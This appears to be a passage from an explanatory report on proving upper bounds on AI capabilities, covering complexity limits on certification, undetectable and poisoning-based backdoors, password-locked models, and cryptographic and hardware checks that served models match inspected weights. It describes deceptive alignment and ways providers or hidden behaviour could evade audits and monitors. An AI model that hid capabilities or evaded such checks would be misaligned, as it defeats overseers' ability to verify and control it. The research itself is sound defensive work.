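That assumption can fail in the cases that matter for an upper bound on capabilities. Suppose that in the example with three conditions, a single hidden trigger sets off all three. The probability of a catastrophe could then be one in a million instead of 10⁻¹⁸, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A password-locked model has a trigger of this kind, and an explanation that omitted the password could lead to too low an estimate of what the model can do. The estimator also cannot always check the explanation. The center accepts this because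 some facts about how training selected the weights have no short proof.

Like the compact proofs, these estimates concern an average over a specified range of inputs. Unlike bell curves, the prompts that people write have no simple formula, and Wu and colleagues list such inputs as an open problem. They also expect that estimates for trained networks will require a record of the training run, to identify the structure that training added. Someone who has only the finished weights would have to identify that structure without the record.

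## When inspection is computationally out of reach

Even if researchers can one day reverse engineer much larger networks, knowing how a network works will not always be enough to say what it can never do. Complexity theory shows that working out those limits can take more computation than anyone could carry out, even for an inspector who sees and understands every weight.

### Short evidence for "some", perhaps none for "all"

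Suppose an inspector wants to know whether any prompt of up to 100 tokens makes a network print a certain forbidden text. Anyone who has such a prompt can show that it works by running the network once. The question is in NP because a yes answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, but finding such a prompt may still be very hard.

The claim that *no* such prompt exists belongs to co-NP, the class of claims that have short, checkable evidence against them whenever they are false. Here, one such prompt is enough to refute the claim. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and co-NP differ, which would mean that some true claims in co-NP have no short proofs, and this may be one of them. An upper bound on capabilities has the same form because it is a claim about all prompts.

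Feng and Stiller, who also ran the experiments with planted secrets, proved that deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. They also proved that certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete when the network always picks the most likely token. If every safe network had a short certificate that a computer could check quickly, NP and co-NP would be the same class. The theorems cover any kind of output that a fast program can recognise as forbidden.

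The proof uses networks that are very easy to understand. It starts from a 3-SAT problem, in which one condition might be that $x_1$ is true, $x_2$ is true or $x_3$ is false. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check this condition by testing whether

$$x_1 + x_2 - x_3 \ge 0$$

The first layer has one such neuron for each condition. A neuron in the second layer tests whether all the conditions hold, and if they do, the network prints the forbidden text. The prompt is a string of 0s and 1s that sets the variables, so some prompt produces the forbidden text exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. An inspector who could explain every weight would still have to solve the 3-SAT problem to find out whether the network is safe.

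The faster SAT algorithms of October 2026 do not change these classifications, because they still take more than polynomial time.

### When the model chooses tokens at random

Language models usually pick tokens at random, so a developer might promise only that no prompt causes a leak more than 1% of the time. A single leak then doesn't refute the claim. To check a suspicious prompt exactly, the inspector has to count how many of the $2^m$ possible sequences of random bits lead to a leak, where $m$ is the number of random bits the run uses.

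Feng and Stiller proved that certifying an exact threshold is $\text{co-NP}^{\text{PP}}$-complete for every fixed threshold between 0 and 1. PP is a class of problems about whether more than half of all random choices give a certain result. The superscript means the problem would still be in co-NP for someone who could solve PP problems in a single step.

Certification drops back to co-NP if the network's only random step is a final draw from a table of probabilities it has computed. In a chain of thought, however, each randomly chosen token affects the later ones. Feng and Stiller designed a transformer that samples every token by a standard rule, and certifying a 50% threshold for it is as hard as in the general case.

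Allowing a margin of error makes each prompt easier to check. If the inspector only has to tell a leak rate above 2% from one below 1%, a few thousand runs of a prompt will usually be enough, but the inspector still has to consider every prompt.

### Attention models with and without an efficient method

These results cover networks in general, and some restricted architectures are much easier to certify. Feng and Stiller consider a model with a single attention head that covers the whole text and chooses between two answers, one of them forbidden. The forbidden answer wins when the following score is positive:

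$$f(x) = \beta + \frac{\sum_i a_i(x_i)}{\sum_i b_i(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position *i*, $b_i$ is the attention it gets, $a_i$ is that attention multiplied by the value the token contributes, and β is a constant. Attention is always positive, so multiplying by the denominator gives an equivalent condition:

$$\sum_i \left[a_i(x_i) + \beta\, b_i(x_i)\right] > 0$$

Each term now depends on only one token. The inspector can find the largest term at each position and add these terms up. If even this total is not positive, no prompt produces the forbidden answer. For 1,000 positions and Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, the inspector computes 262 million terms instead of checking about $10^{5418}$ prompts.

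The method still works if earlier layers process the text locally, so that each term depends on a window of *R* neighbouring tokens. The inspector moves along the text and keeps the best total for each possible sequence of the last *R* tokens. With a vocabulary of two symbols and *R* = 20, there are about a million such sequences. But one of Gemma 3 1B's local layers covers 512 tokens, which allows about $10^{2774}$ sequences, so the method would be useless even for a model with one such layer.

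A second head in the final layer makes exact certification co-NP-complete. Multiplying by both denominators produces terms that mix different positions, so the best token at one position depends on the tokens at other positions. For a fixed number of heads, an efficient method exists if the best score is never too close to zero.

A model with two layers, each with one attention head covering the whole text, is hard to certify even with that kind of margin. The proof uses max-cut, the problem of deciding whether a graph's vertices can be split into two groups with at least a given number of edges between them. The prompt assigns each vertex to a group, the first layer identifies the edges between groups, and the second counts them. The forbidden answer appears only if the count is high enough.

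Gemma 3 1B has four layers that cover the whole text, so it is outside the easy class. This doesn't prove that its particular weights are hard to certify, because Feng and Stiller's theorems apply to families of problems in which the weights or the prompts vary.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by bounding the system instead of the network. If a filter tests every output and replaces forbidden ones with a harmless message, the system is safe by construction, provided the test is correct. But anyone with a copy of the weights can run the network without the filter.

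### Earlier results on simpler networks

Researchers had already found similar limits for networks built from ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. The proof left a gap, because it needed short evidence that a network violates a property, and an input that triggers the violation is made of real numbers that might have needed too many digits. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) fixed this by using a list of which neurons are on as the evidence. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly find a suitable input.

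Making the network small in other ways does not help much. In *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a single layer always gives different outputs for different inputs, even if each neuron has at most two inputs. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved that verification is still NP-complete for networks with only four neurons per layer.

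Bournez and colleagues also studied networks that repeatedly process their own output, and asked whether the network ever reaches a forbidden region.

| Limit on the number of repetitions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| No larger than the description of the problem | NP-complete |
| A number written in ordinary digits, which can be exponentially large | NEXP-complete, so provably impossible in polynomial time |
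| None | Undecidable, so no program can always give the right answer |

The results in the last two rows depend on exact arithmetic, because the network stores its working memory in the digits of a few numbers. With four 16-bit values, it would have only $2^{64}$ possible states, and an inspector could in principle check them all. For real networks, the more relevant finding is that the difficulty grows with the number of steps rather than the width.

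Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of real networks for use on board aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, which gives $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, but their program only occasionally had to split a neuron into separate cases. This is good evidence that NP-completeness does not make every useful proof impossible. It is weaker evidence about language models, which are vastly larger. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), only a few papers address the verification of transformers.

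### Hidden behaviour

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to mislead the inspector. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviour is undetectable to anyone with realistic computing power, even with full access to the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* reaches a pessimistic conclusion about inspecting a finished model without reference to any particular input, at least in the worst case.

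The cryptographic limit applies to claims that depend on what a network's particular weights do, such as a claim that no prompt unlocks a hidden skill. It does not affect bounds that hold for every setting of the weights, such as the maximum number of bits they can store.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set the inspector an easier task. The model is in use, an input arrives, and the defender has to judge whether that input triggers hidden behaviour. They define the task as a game between an attacker and a defender:

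1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* that answers yes or no.
2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function *f\** that gives the opposite answer to the trigger but disagrees with *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, and has to say which.

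Both functions must belong to the same class, such as all networks with a given architecture, and the defender sees the full description of the one it is given. The trigger must be random because attackers who could choose it could take any two functions that differ on a rare input and call either one the original, and the defender could do no better than guess.

### What learning has to do with defence

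Without limits on computation, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, functions that output yes for every number above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1. They can output either answer for a single number, but never yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center. With a billion 16-bit weights, it is at most 16 billion, because the weights can encode at most $2^{16 \text{ billion}}$ different functions, and producing every pattern on *d* inputs takes $2^d$.

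Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best possible chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where *d* is the VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. If ε is at least about 1/*d*, the attacker can use *d* inputs on which every pattern is possible and reverse the answer to one of them. The new pattern looks no stranger than the old one, so the defender has nothing to go on.

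If ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, the defender can train a new function on a sample of the suspect function's outputs. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which *f* and *f\** disagree, but large enough to learn from. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a vote of the learned functions' outputs on the input in question. If the result differs from the suspect function's output, the defender reports a trigger.

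Suppose *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. A sample of about 200,000 examples then has at most a 20% chance of including a disagreement, and a function learned from clean examples is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. With enough votes, the defender loses about 1.5% of games.

The best known learning method for the defender takes exponential time. If the class has a fast learning method, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defender can do noticeably better than random guessing for polynomial-size circuits. These circuits can be written in a form that hides how they work, and they are roughly as expressive as neural networks.

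Defences that don't rely on learning are also possible. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If two trees disagree on at most one input in $2^{80}$, then on the trigger at least one of them must reach a leaf 40 or more questions deep. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a billion random inputs reach that depth. The defender can therefore count the questions and report a trigger if there are too many.

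Nobody knows whether a similar shortcut exists for circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A positive answer would matter because such circuits can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. But looking for unusual activity in individual gates would not be enough. Christiano and colleagues describe a formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input, even though every gate in it receives only combinations of values that are common on ordinary inputs.

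Even a perfect defender would not establish an upper bound on the network's capabilities. It would be a good monitor for a developer's own service, but, like an output filter, it offers no protection once someone else has the weights.

Another approach is to clean the network without finding out whether it contains anything hidden. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) shows that this cannot always be much faster than training a new network. If the suspect network contains nothing hidden, querying it only provides correct outputs for chosen inputs. An earlier theorem shows that choosing the inputs does not make learning much faster than using random examples if the method must work for every distribution of inputs. Faster cleaning is possible for some restricted classes of functions.

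### Do ordinary networks behave like the worst case?

A reasonable objection is that nobody trains a language model to encode a 3-SAT problem. A worst-case theorem does not establish how hard a typical network is to inspect, and Feng and Stiller state that their results on attention do not classify any fixed pretrained model. Some networks may have a simple feature that settles the question, like the imaginary network that always answers 63.

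The difficulty can arise even without strange weights. Feng and Stiller also constructed a single transformer, with fixed weights, that reads a formula at the start of the prompt and checks whether the rest of the prompt satisfies it. Certifying that no continuation makes it print the forbidden answer is co-NP-complete. Any model that can reliably check such formulas in its chain of thought poses the same problem if a user asks it to print a certain word only when the check succeeds. Checking formulas is an ordinary skill, so more capable models can follow more prompts of this kind. Developers mostly make inability arguments about weak models, so there is some hope that the claims they need are easier to prove.

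The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce the precise structures its proof uses for concealment. It finds it much more plausible that training obscures a network's workings in a looser sense, since most trained networks are already largely unreadable to people. The Center is interested in the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and differently once it recognises that training is over. The trigger would then depend on the model's own reasoning instead of being random. A new model trained to imitate the suspect one might develop the same problem, so the voting defence could fail.

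*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for backdoors installed by poisoning the training data, which is a common route. If the network learns the rule for which inputs are triggers only from the labels of its training examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. In tests on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a defender could reconstruct the rules that training could install. When Kaneko used a rule designed to be hard to learn, both the attacker and the defender stayed at chance level.

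But the defender needs representative examples of the triggers, and access to the weights does not provide them. An inspector who doesn't suspect a hidden skill has no examples to learn from. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that one exists, and the theorem covers only reconstruction.

Watching the training run could help more. In the proof about general circuits, a defender who knew the attacker's secret information could easily spot the trigger, so Christiano and colleagues suggest that a record of training might make detection feasible despite obfuscation. The record would have to include more than the data. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) points out that one known kind of hidden behaviour is undetectable even to someone who sees the whole model and all its training data. Kaneko's theorem likewise does not cover behaviour introduced through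 the random numbers used in training or direct edits to the weights. An observer would therefore have to know where the random numbers came from and that nobody changed the weights outside the recorded procedure.

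## Making the evidence credible to another party

A proof that Gemma 3 1B cannot reproduce 200 million random keys applies to a service offered under that name only if the company runs the inspected weights in the declared architecture, attaches nothing else and has changed nothing since the inspection. A company that wants to look harmless has an incentive to show a weak model and run a strong one. Evaluators who rely on tests have the same problem. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that they cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

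### Tying the inspected weights to the replies

An owner can publish a commitment to record which weights were inspected. The simplest kind is a hash, a string of perhaps 256 bits that a standard program computes from the weight file. Nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash, so anyone who later receives a file can check whether it is the inspected one. Checking Gemma's 2 gigabytes takes seconds. The owner can also hash each layer separately and combine the hashes in pairs until one is left, forming a Merkle tree. The owner can then reveal one layer later and show that it belonged to the committed file without revealing the others.

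A commitment doesn't show which weights produced a particular reply. If the weights are public, customers can run them and compare the results. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for 31 endpoints (addresses to which customers send prompts) through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024.

Two honest runs of a model usually give different answers because the model picks tokens at random. Gao and colleagues therefore compared distributions of answers. They took two answers *y* and *y′* from the reference weights and two answers *z* and *z′* from the endpoint, all to the same prompt, and estimated

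$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where *k* measures how many positions in two answers contain the same character. If the endpoint runs the reference model, answers from different sources match as often as answers from the same source, and the result is zero on average.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints had output distributions that differed from those of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that would affect the outputs. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test. Gao and colleagues state that they shared no results with providers before publication.)

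Rounding the weights or setting the sampling rule incorrectly can change the outputs, so a failed audit doesn't prove that a provider substituted another model. It also doesn't show whether the endpoint is more or less capable than the reference. The bigger problem for an upper bound is that a provider could pass the audit while still sending some requests to a stronger model. One test collected ten answers to each of 25 prompts. If a provider sends one request in 1,000 to a stronger model, there is a 78% chance that none of those 250 answers comes from it.

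Inspectors can check individual replies more strictly if they know the random numbers used for sampling. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues use a common sampling method that adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. An inspector with the weights, the prompt and the seed that generates the random numbers can work out which token the model should have picked. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The rest differed because small rounding differences between machines can change which token is picked when the top totals are close. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original.

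Other methods record a fingerprint of the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this only shows that the model could have read the text and produced those activations. A provider could have a stronger model write the reply, then run the declared model over it and pass the check. Checking against the seed prevents this, as long as the provider can't choose the seed.

Both of these checks require the weights, but an outsider without them can still look for shared mistakes. Li found that how often two models give the same wrong answers about obscure facts helps distinguish models that share weights from separately trained ones. This might expose a crude substitution, but it can't establish that two files are identical.

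### Proving a reply without revealing the weights

A company with secret weights can attach a zero-knowledge proof to its reply, a file that lets a checker confirm that the committed weights produced the reply, without revealing anything else about them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes such a system, FlashProve, and suggests that such proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

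These proofs rely on random checks that are much quicker than repeating the calculation. Suppose a company claims that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion individual multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers *r* after the company has announced *C*, and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes only three million. If all arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Proof systems for language models use related checks on every layer and connect them to the commitment, so the checker doesn't need to see the matrices.

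The time needed to prove a forward pass has fallen quickly. Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2025 that an earlier system took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters, after taking 986 seconds for the commitment. The next table shows figures for three systems from November 2026: FlashProve, as described by Pogorelec, and the systems presented in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

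| System | Model | Cost | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times ordinary serving per GPU, 19 MB per proof, 17 seconds to check | By default, one token that follows a text of up to 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times the computation itself, 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, 19 seconds to check | Every token of the reply, including random sampling |
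| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds of GPU time, 8 MiB per proof | A random sample of the computation |

Each design has a significant weakness. Solberg notes that Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment takes 39 minutes to compute and covers only about 16 million requests. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the program all match. FlashProve-Next is designed to catch providers who save a lot of computation, and its default settings tolerate deviations in just under half of the computation or half of the tokens. A provider could use that allowance to insert text from a stronger model. Song calculates that lowering the tolerance to 10% would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

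FlashProve and Sable also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result. This changes the model somewhat. Sable's most likely token matches the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions, though scores on two benchmarks with Qwen3 models stay within 1.7 points. Storage and depth limits still apply if an inspector derives them for the whole-number version, but findings about the original's exact behaviour might not carry over.

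Faster methods exist if the checker accepts weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how separable different models are. Committing to a record of the computation takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas the earlier zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove inference for a 7-billion-parameter model.

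### Architecture, precision and loops

A proof of inference can also verify the architecture, since the company and the checker have to agree beforehand on the exact calculation. If the agreed calculation runs 32 layers twice and rounds each value to 8 bits, a company that runs the layers four times can't produce a valid proof from that run. The checker can then apply a bound on serial depth to the reply the proof covers.

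This works only if the checker knows the number of layers and loops. Song designed FlashProve-Next to hide a model's depth and width and publish only maximum sizes. A maximum depth would be enough for an upper bound, although the bound would be loose if the maximum were much larger than the actual depth. Without such evidence, outsiders have to rely on statements like the one OpenAI's chief scientist made about Astra's depth.

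Hardware attestation can cover the same settings with much less computation, because the model runs its normal arithmetic and nobody has to prove each operation. The chip runs software in a protected area and signs a certificate that identifies the code. An auditor compares the certificate with the hash of published source code. If the code checks the hash of the weight file before loading it and fixes the number of loops, the certificate covers those too.

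But the checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer, firmware and resistance to tampering. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that, according to NVIDIA's documentation, the H100's protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters a great deal when the party suspected of cheating owns the building where the chips are kept.

Recent failures have mostly involved software. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at Phala, a provider that relies on protected machines, where the affected server ran in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, attackers ran malicious code inside the protected software in November 2026. They got in through a function that updates the model's weights, for which NEAR had never set a password. Teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had warned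 in August that such functions had no password, but it missed the two flaws that made the attack possible. A certificate can therefore correctly identify a program that lets someone replace the weights.

### Other models, tools and memory

A valid proof of inference for a small model can conceal help from a larger one. Suppose a company has the larger model solve a customer's problem, puts the solution into a hidden prompt, and asks the small model to copy it out. The proof will correctly confirm that the small model's weights produced the reply.

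Song partly deals with this by having the provider commit to its hidden prompts and templates, and by checking how the system assembles the full input. But FlashProve-Next doesn't verify that an external tool's output is true, and its first version doesn't cover text from other models. Song suggests that a provider could commit to each of those models separately. An inspector could then bound the combined system's capabilities if the provider declares every part of it.

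Finding undeclared parts requires accounting for the owner's other computers. Research on verifying international AI agreements has concentrated on this problem. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes proposals to check that monitored chips run only permitted models and do no training. These proposals need a way to detect undeclared computation, as well as proofs or repeated calculations.

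Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one such method by placing a sensor around a GPU's power supply. Kimpson trained a detector only on the current drawn during declared work, which consisted of idling and running models. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when the operator used one of five disguises. When hidden training alternated with declared work, it caught all 188 episodes, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, an operator who secretly trained a model while the inspector recorded the "declared" work could make the detector miss later training without any warning.

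Since running a model counts as permitted work, this detector is not designed to notice a second model that answers prompts. Records of computing use could help find one. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the GPU-hours, user, model and data for every workload. They argue that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Six percent of a large developer's computers would be more than enough to run a strong model for a few selected users.

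These tools would also take time to deploy. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, still see verification as a way for the US and China to cooperate on more risks, with greater confidence that the other side is keeping its promises.

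A verified pause in training would support a different kind of upper bound. If nobody has trained a model since a certain date, no model's weights can contain anything learned after that date. Better prompts, tools and stored notes could still help existing models achieve more.

### Changes after the inspection

An owner who fine-tunes a model gets a new weight file with a new hash. If every reply comes with a proof or certificate that refers to the inspected file, customers will notice the change. Miller describes public logs that keep old certificates, so an auditor can check later which software ran on a given day.

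Gao and colleagues' tests can detect some changes without the owner's help, by comparing an endpoint's current answers with earlier ones. In simulations, the tests detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. Training a model on computer code changed how it continued passages from Wikipedia. But an owner who wanted to hide an update could train the model to keep its old answers on ordinary prompts, as the developers of password-locked models did.

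Hashes and logs establish that a particular service has not changed, but they cannot prevent someone from copying the weights and retraining them on another computer. They are therefore useful to the service's customers but much less useful to a regulator worried about what the owner does in private. For this reason, the safety cases that Buhl and colleagues propose specify a system's architecture, training, safeguards and permitted users, and an independent party reviews the argument. If any of these details change, the reviewer must decide whether the argument still applies.

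### What partial disclosure can support

Full access would let an inspector copy weights that may have been very expensive to train, so owners usually prefer to reveal less. Different partial disclosures can support considerably different bounds.

| What the owner reveals | Bound it could support | How the owner could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters and bits in each | How many arbitrary facts the weights can store | Count only the active parameters, or leave out an adapter or database |
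| Architecture and running instructions | Serial depth, and other limits that hold for all weights | Run more loops, or pass hidden vectors from one token to the next |
| Random sample of layers | Very little on its own, but it can check declared sizes and precision | Hide something in a layer that the inspector is unlikely to pick |
| Training record | Absence of certain facts, and an estimate of training compute | Omit data, a teacher model or a later training run |
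| Full weights | Storage and depth, plus whatever analysis or proof can establish about the present values | Hand over a different file, or hide behaviour in the real one |

An outsider can sometimes tell that a declared parameter count is too low, because the model recalls more arbitrary facts than that many weights could hold. Training the model to refuse questions can hide this.

The architecture is especially useful to an inspector because disclosing it reveals nothing the model has learned, and retraining can't remove the limits it supports. Sheffield and colleagues argue that developers should report the serial depth of their models and disclose when a shallow model learned from a much deeper one, since the shallow model might inherit skills it could not have acquired by itself.

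Sampling layers works well for properties that all the layers share, but poorly for finding one unusual layer. Suppose an owner commits to Gemma 3 1B's 26 layers and an inspector opens five at random. If one layer differs from its description, the chance of missing it is

$$\frac{21}{26} \approx 81\%$$

An average layer has about 27 million parameters, so one unseen layer could in theory store over three million random 128-bit keys. Even if all 26 layers fit their description, an inspector who had seen only five would know little about the skills the layers produce together.

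A training record can support claims that a model lacks certain knowledge, which are hard to establish from the weights, but the record is itself hard to verify. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which develops zero-knowledge proofs of training, proving a forward pass on 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with one to two billion parameters. At 41 seconds each, proving the forward passes for Gemma's two trillion training tokens would take about 5,000 years on the same hardware. Inspectors would therefore have to check a random sample of training steps, which could miss a short training run on dangerous material.

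Owners may be able to prove facts about secret weights without revealing them. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues use a network's weights to calculate a bound on its performance. An owner could give a zero-knowledge proof that this calculation, applied to the committed weights, produces the claimed bound, and the inspector would learn only the bound. But nobody can calculate a useful bound on a dangerous skill in a language model, so better cryptography alone would not help.

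The inspector's program could also run where the weights are stored, on a protected machine that releases only an agreed result. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how third parties could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure. A protected machine keeps the owner's secrets safe, but the inspector still needs enough freedom to try fine-tuning and unexpected prompts. If the owner has to approve every test, it can prepare the model for them.

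### When the inspector is an AI system

Game theorists have studied programs that read each other's code before deciding what to do. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this can make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program.

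Later researchers removed the need for identical code. In a 2014 paper, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues designed a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs cooperate even if they are written differently.

These theorems show what a program will do in one situation, but an upper bound on capability has to cover what it could do in every permitted use. A program capable of great harm can pass if its code guarantees cooperation in this game, and a harmless program can fail. The theorems also assume that each program sees the code the other will really run. Real AI systems would need commitments, proofs or attestation to establish this.

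Comparing code can still give one useful bound on ability. If an AI system confirms that another has the same weights, architecture, tools and computing budget, the other can't do anything the first couldn't do with the same inputs. The first system can check the match by comparing hashes and running conditions, and neither system needs to understand its own weights. But the first system may underestimate its own abilities, and the bound no longer holds if the other has more time or access to different notes.

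For systems that are not identical, an AI inspector faces the same computational limits as a human one, and current language models can interpret the weights only of very small networks. An AI inspector's main advantage may be confidentiality. It could examine two companies' models on a protected machine, release a short verdict and then delete everything it had learned, which a human expert cannot do. Both companies would first have to check the inspector, since whoever trained it could have taught it to overlook certain models.
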